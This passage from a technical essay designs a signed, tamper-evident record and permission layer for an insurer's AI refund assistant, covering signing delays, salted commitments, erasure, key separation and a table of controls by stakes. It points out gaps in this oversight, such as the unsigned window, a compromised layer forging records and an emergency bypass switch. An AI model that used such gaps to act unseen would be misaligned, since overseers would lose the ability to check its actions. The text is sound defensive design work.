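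Signing records in batches also adds delay. At 35 records a second, a batch of 1,000 fills in about 29 seconds. At night, with a tenth of the traffic, it takes almost five minutes. Until the layer signs the root, an administrator can change a record without any signature revealing it. The layer can limit this delay, for example by signing a root every ten seconds even if the batch isn't full. Building and signing the tree takes almost no time. Beshane's prototype did both for 100,000 records, about 48 minutes of the insurer's traffic, in 97 milliseconds.

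The layer can combine the two kinds of signature by signing each record immediately with Ed25519, then signing each batch's root with ML-DSA-65. This takes about 202 MB a day and protects each record against quantum computers within half a minute at average traffic. The insurer must keep every record in a batch, or at least its hash, to recompute the proofs.

### Privacy

Replacing data with a hash hides a long conversation but not a short or guessable value. The assistant can refund at most 500 euros, so there are only 50,000 possible amounts in cents. Anyone who sees the plain hash of an amount can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and find the match. A date of birth has even fewer possible values, about 36,500 in a century. Beshane warns that hashes do not keep such fields confidential.

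A salted commitment prevents this. For each value $v$, the layer generates a new random number $r$ of 256 bits, called a salt, and records

$$c = H(r \,\|\, v).$$

Someone without the salt would have to guess it as well as the amount, which is infeasible. To prove the amount to an auditor, the insurer gives her $r$ and $v$, and she computes the hash. Every value needs its own salt. Otherwise, equal values would have equal hashes, and anyone who learned the salt could guess all the values. One salt for each of the 3,000,000 records takes 96 MB a day.

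The insurer should keep the salts and the content outside the log, in a database where it can delete them. Zheng and Yang likewise suggest keeping detailed evidence under privacy controls and publishing only hashes or batch roots. Even then, a customer number and a time in the log show that a particular person contacted the insurer that morning, so the insurer may need to replace the number with a commitment too. Published counts of records also reveal how much business the insurer does.

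The separation also helps with deletion. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. The insurer can instead delete the customer's data and the salts, including the copies in its backups. The commitments stay in the log and every link still verifies, but without the salts nobody can use the commitments to test a guess about her refund. Whether that counts as erasure is a legal question.

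An insurer could also delete evidence against it. To make this harder, the layer can add a signed record of each deletion, with its date and legal reason. An auditor can then see that the insurer deleted the details of REC-90417 a week after the customer complained, although the auditor can't recover them.

The law also allows exceptions, for example when another law requires the insurer to keep a record. The operator still has to choose a retention period. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes keeping sealed logs for five years but calls this "a duration to be reconciled with minimization", the duty to hold no more personal data than necessary. Storing conversations and commitments separately lets the insurer keep the conversations for a short period and the commitments for longer.

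### One component with all the keys

The layer described so far may hold the model provider's API key, the payment credential, and the keys for permits and records, and it also reads customers' medical details. An intruder who takes it over can send themselves money and sign a false record that the payment followed the rules. Errico acknowledges that compromising the policy engine or the receipt store undermines every guarantee.

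A small layer is easier to examine. The security core of Zheng and Yang's prototype has 1,523 lines of Python, which a few people can read closely. But the trusted computing base also includes the Python interpreter, the cryptographic library and the operating system. Nobody has proved that the code implements the design correctly.

Separating the keys limits the damage a stolen key can do. In Zheng and Yang's design, a thief with the key of one ordinary component can sign only for that component's step, while a thief with the key that authorises tasks can authorise himself to do almost anything. The insurer could put the record-signing key on a separate machine, so that an intruder in the policy engine couldn't rewrite old records, though he could still submit false new ones. But each separation adds another machine that can fail. *KYA* (2026) instead protects its log with a secret key that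 the operator holds, which is simpler to run but gives outsiders less to verify.

The operator's incentives matter as much as the design. The insurer suffers the outages and pays for the storage, while much of the benefit goes to customers and regulators, who may use the records against it. This may be one reason *Hearsay* found no agent framework with a record that outsiders can check. After a 43-minute outage, a manager may well ask for a switch that turns the layer off in an emergency, which would make the layer bypassable. People also avoid controls that waste their time. *Mandato* therefore plans to measure how long reviewers take and how often they abandon a review.

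Other incentives favor good records, which protect the insurer when a customer makes a false claim and which business partners can require by contract. Without such pressure, the insurer will probably abandon a burdensome design after its first bad outage, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest controls for the actions that need them. The low-stakes design in the table below is bypassable because it lets the assistant continue without the layer. It suits only an assistant that can't read customer files, since even a harmless question could otherwise lead it to reveal private data.

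| | Low stakes | Medium stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Answering questions about opening hours | Refunds of up to 500 euros | Claim payments of 50,000 euros |
| Control | A check in the harness or at a gateway | The layer alone holds the payment credential | The payment service also requires an exact permit, and two people approve each payment |
| Streamed text | Release it at once | Check each sentence while the model continues | Hold the whole reply |
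| When the record reaches the disk | Within seconds | Before the payment | Before the payment, on two machines |
| Signatures | One root per 1,000 records | Ed25519 on each record and ML-DSA-65 on each root | ML-DSA-65 on each record |
| Outside evidence | None | A witness and the payment service's list | Several witnesses and the payment service's signature |
| If the layer fails | Continue and note the gap | Queue the refunds | Refuse until a replica takes over |
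| Typical added delay | Under 1 ms | About 30 ms | Minutes or hours, mostly waiting for people |
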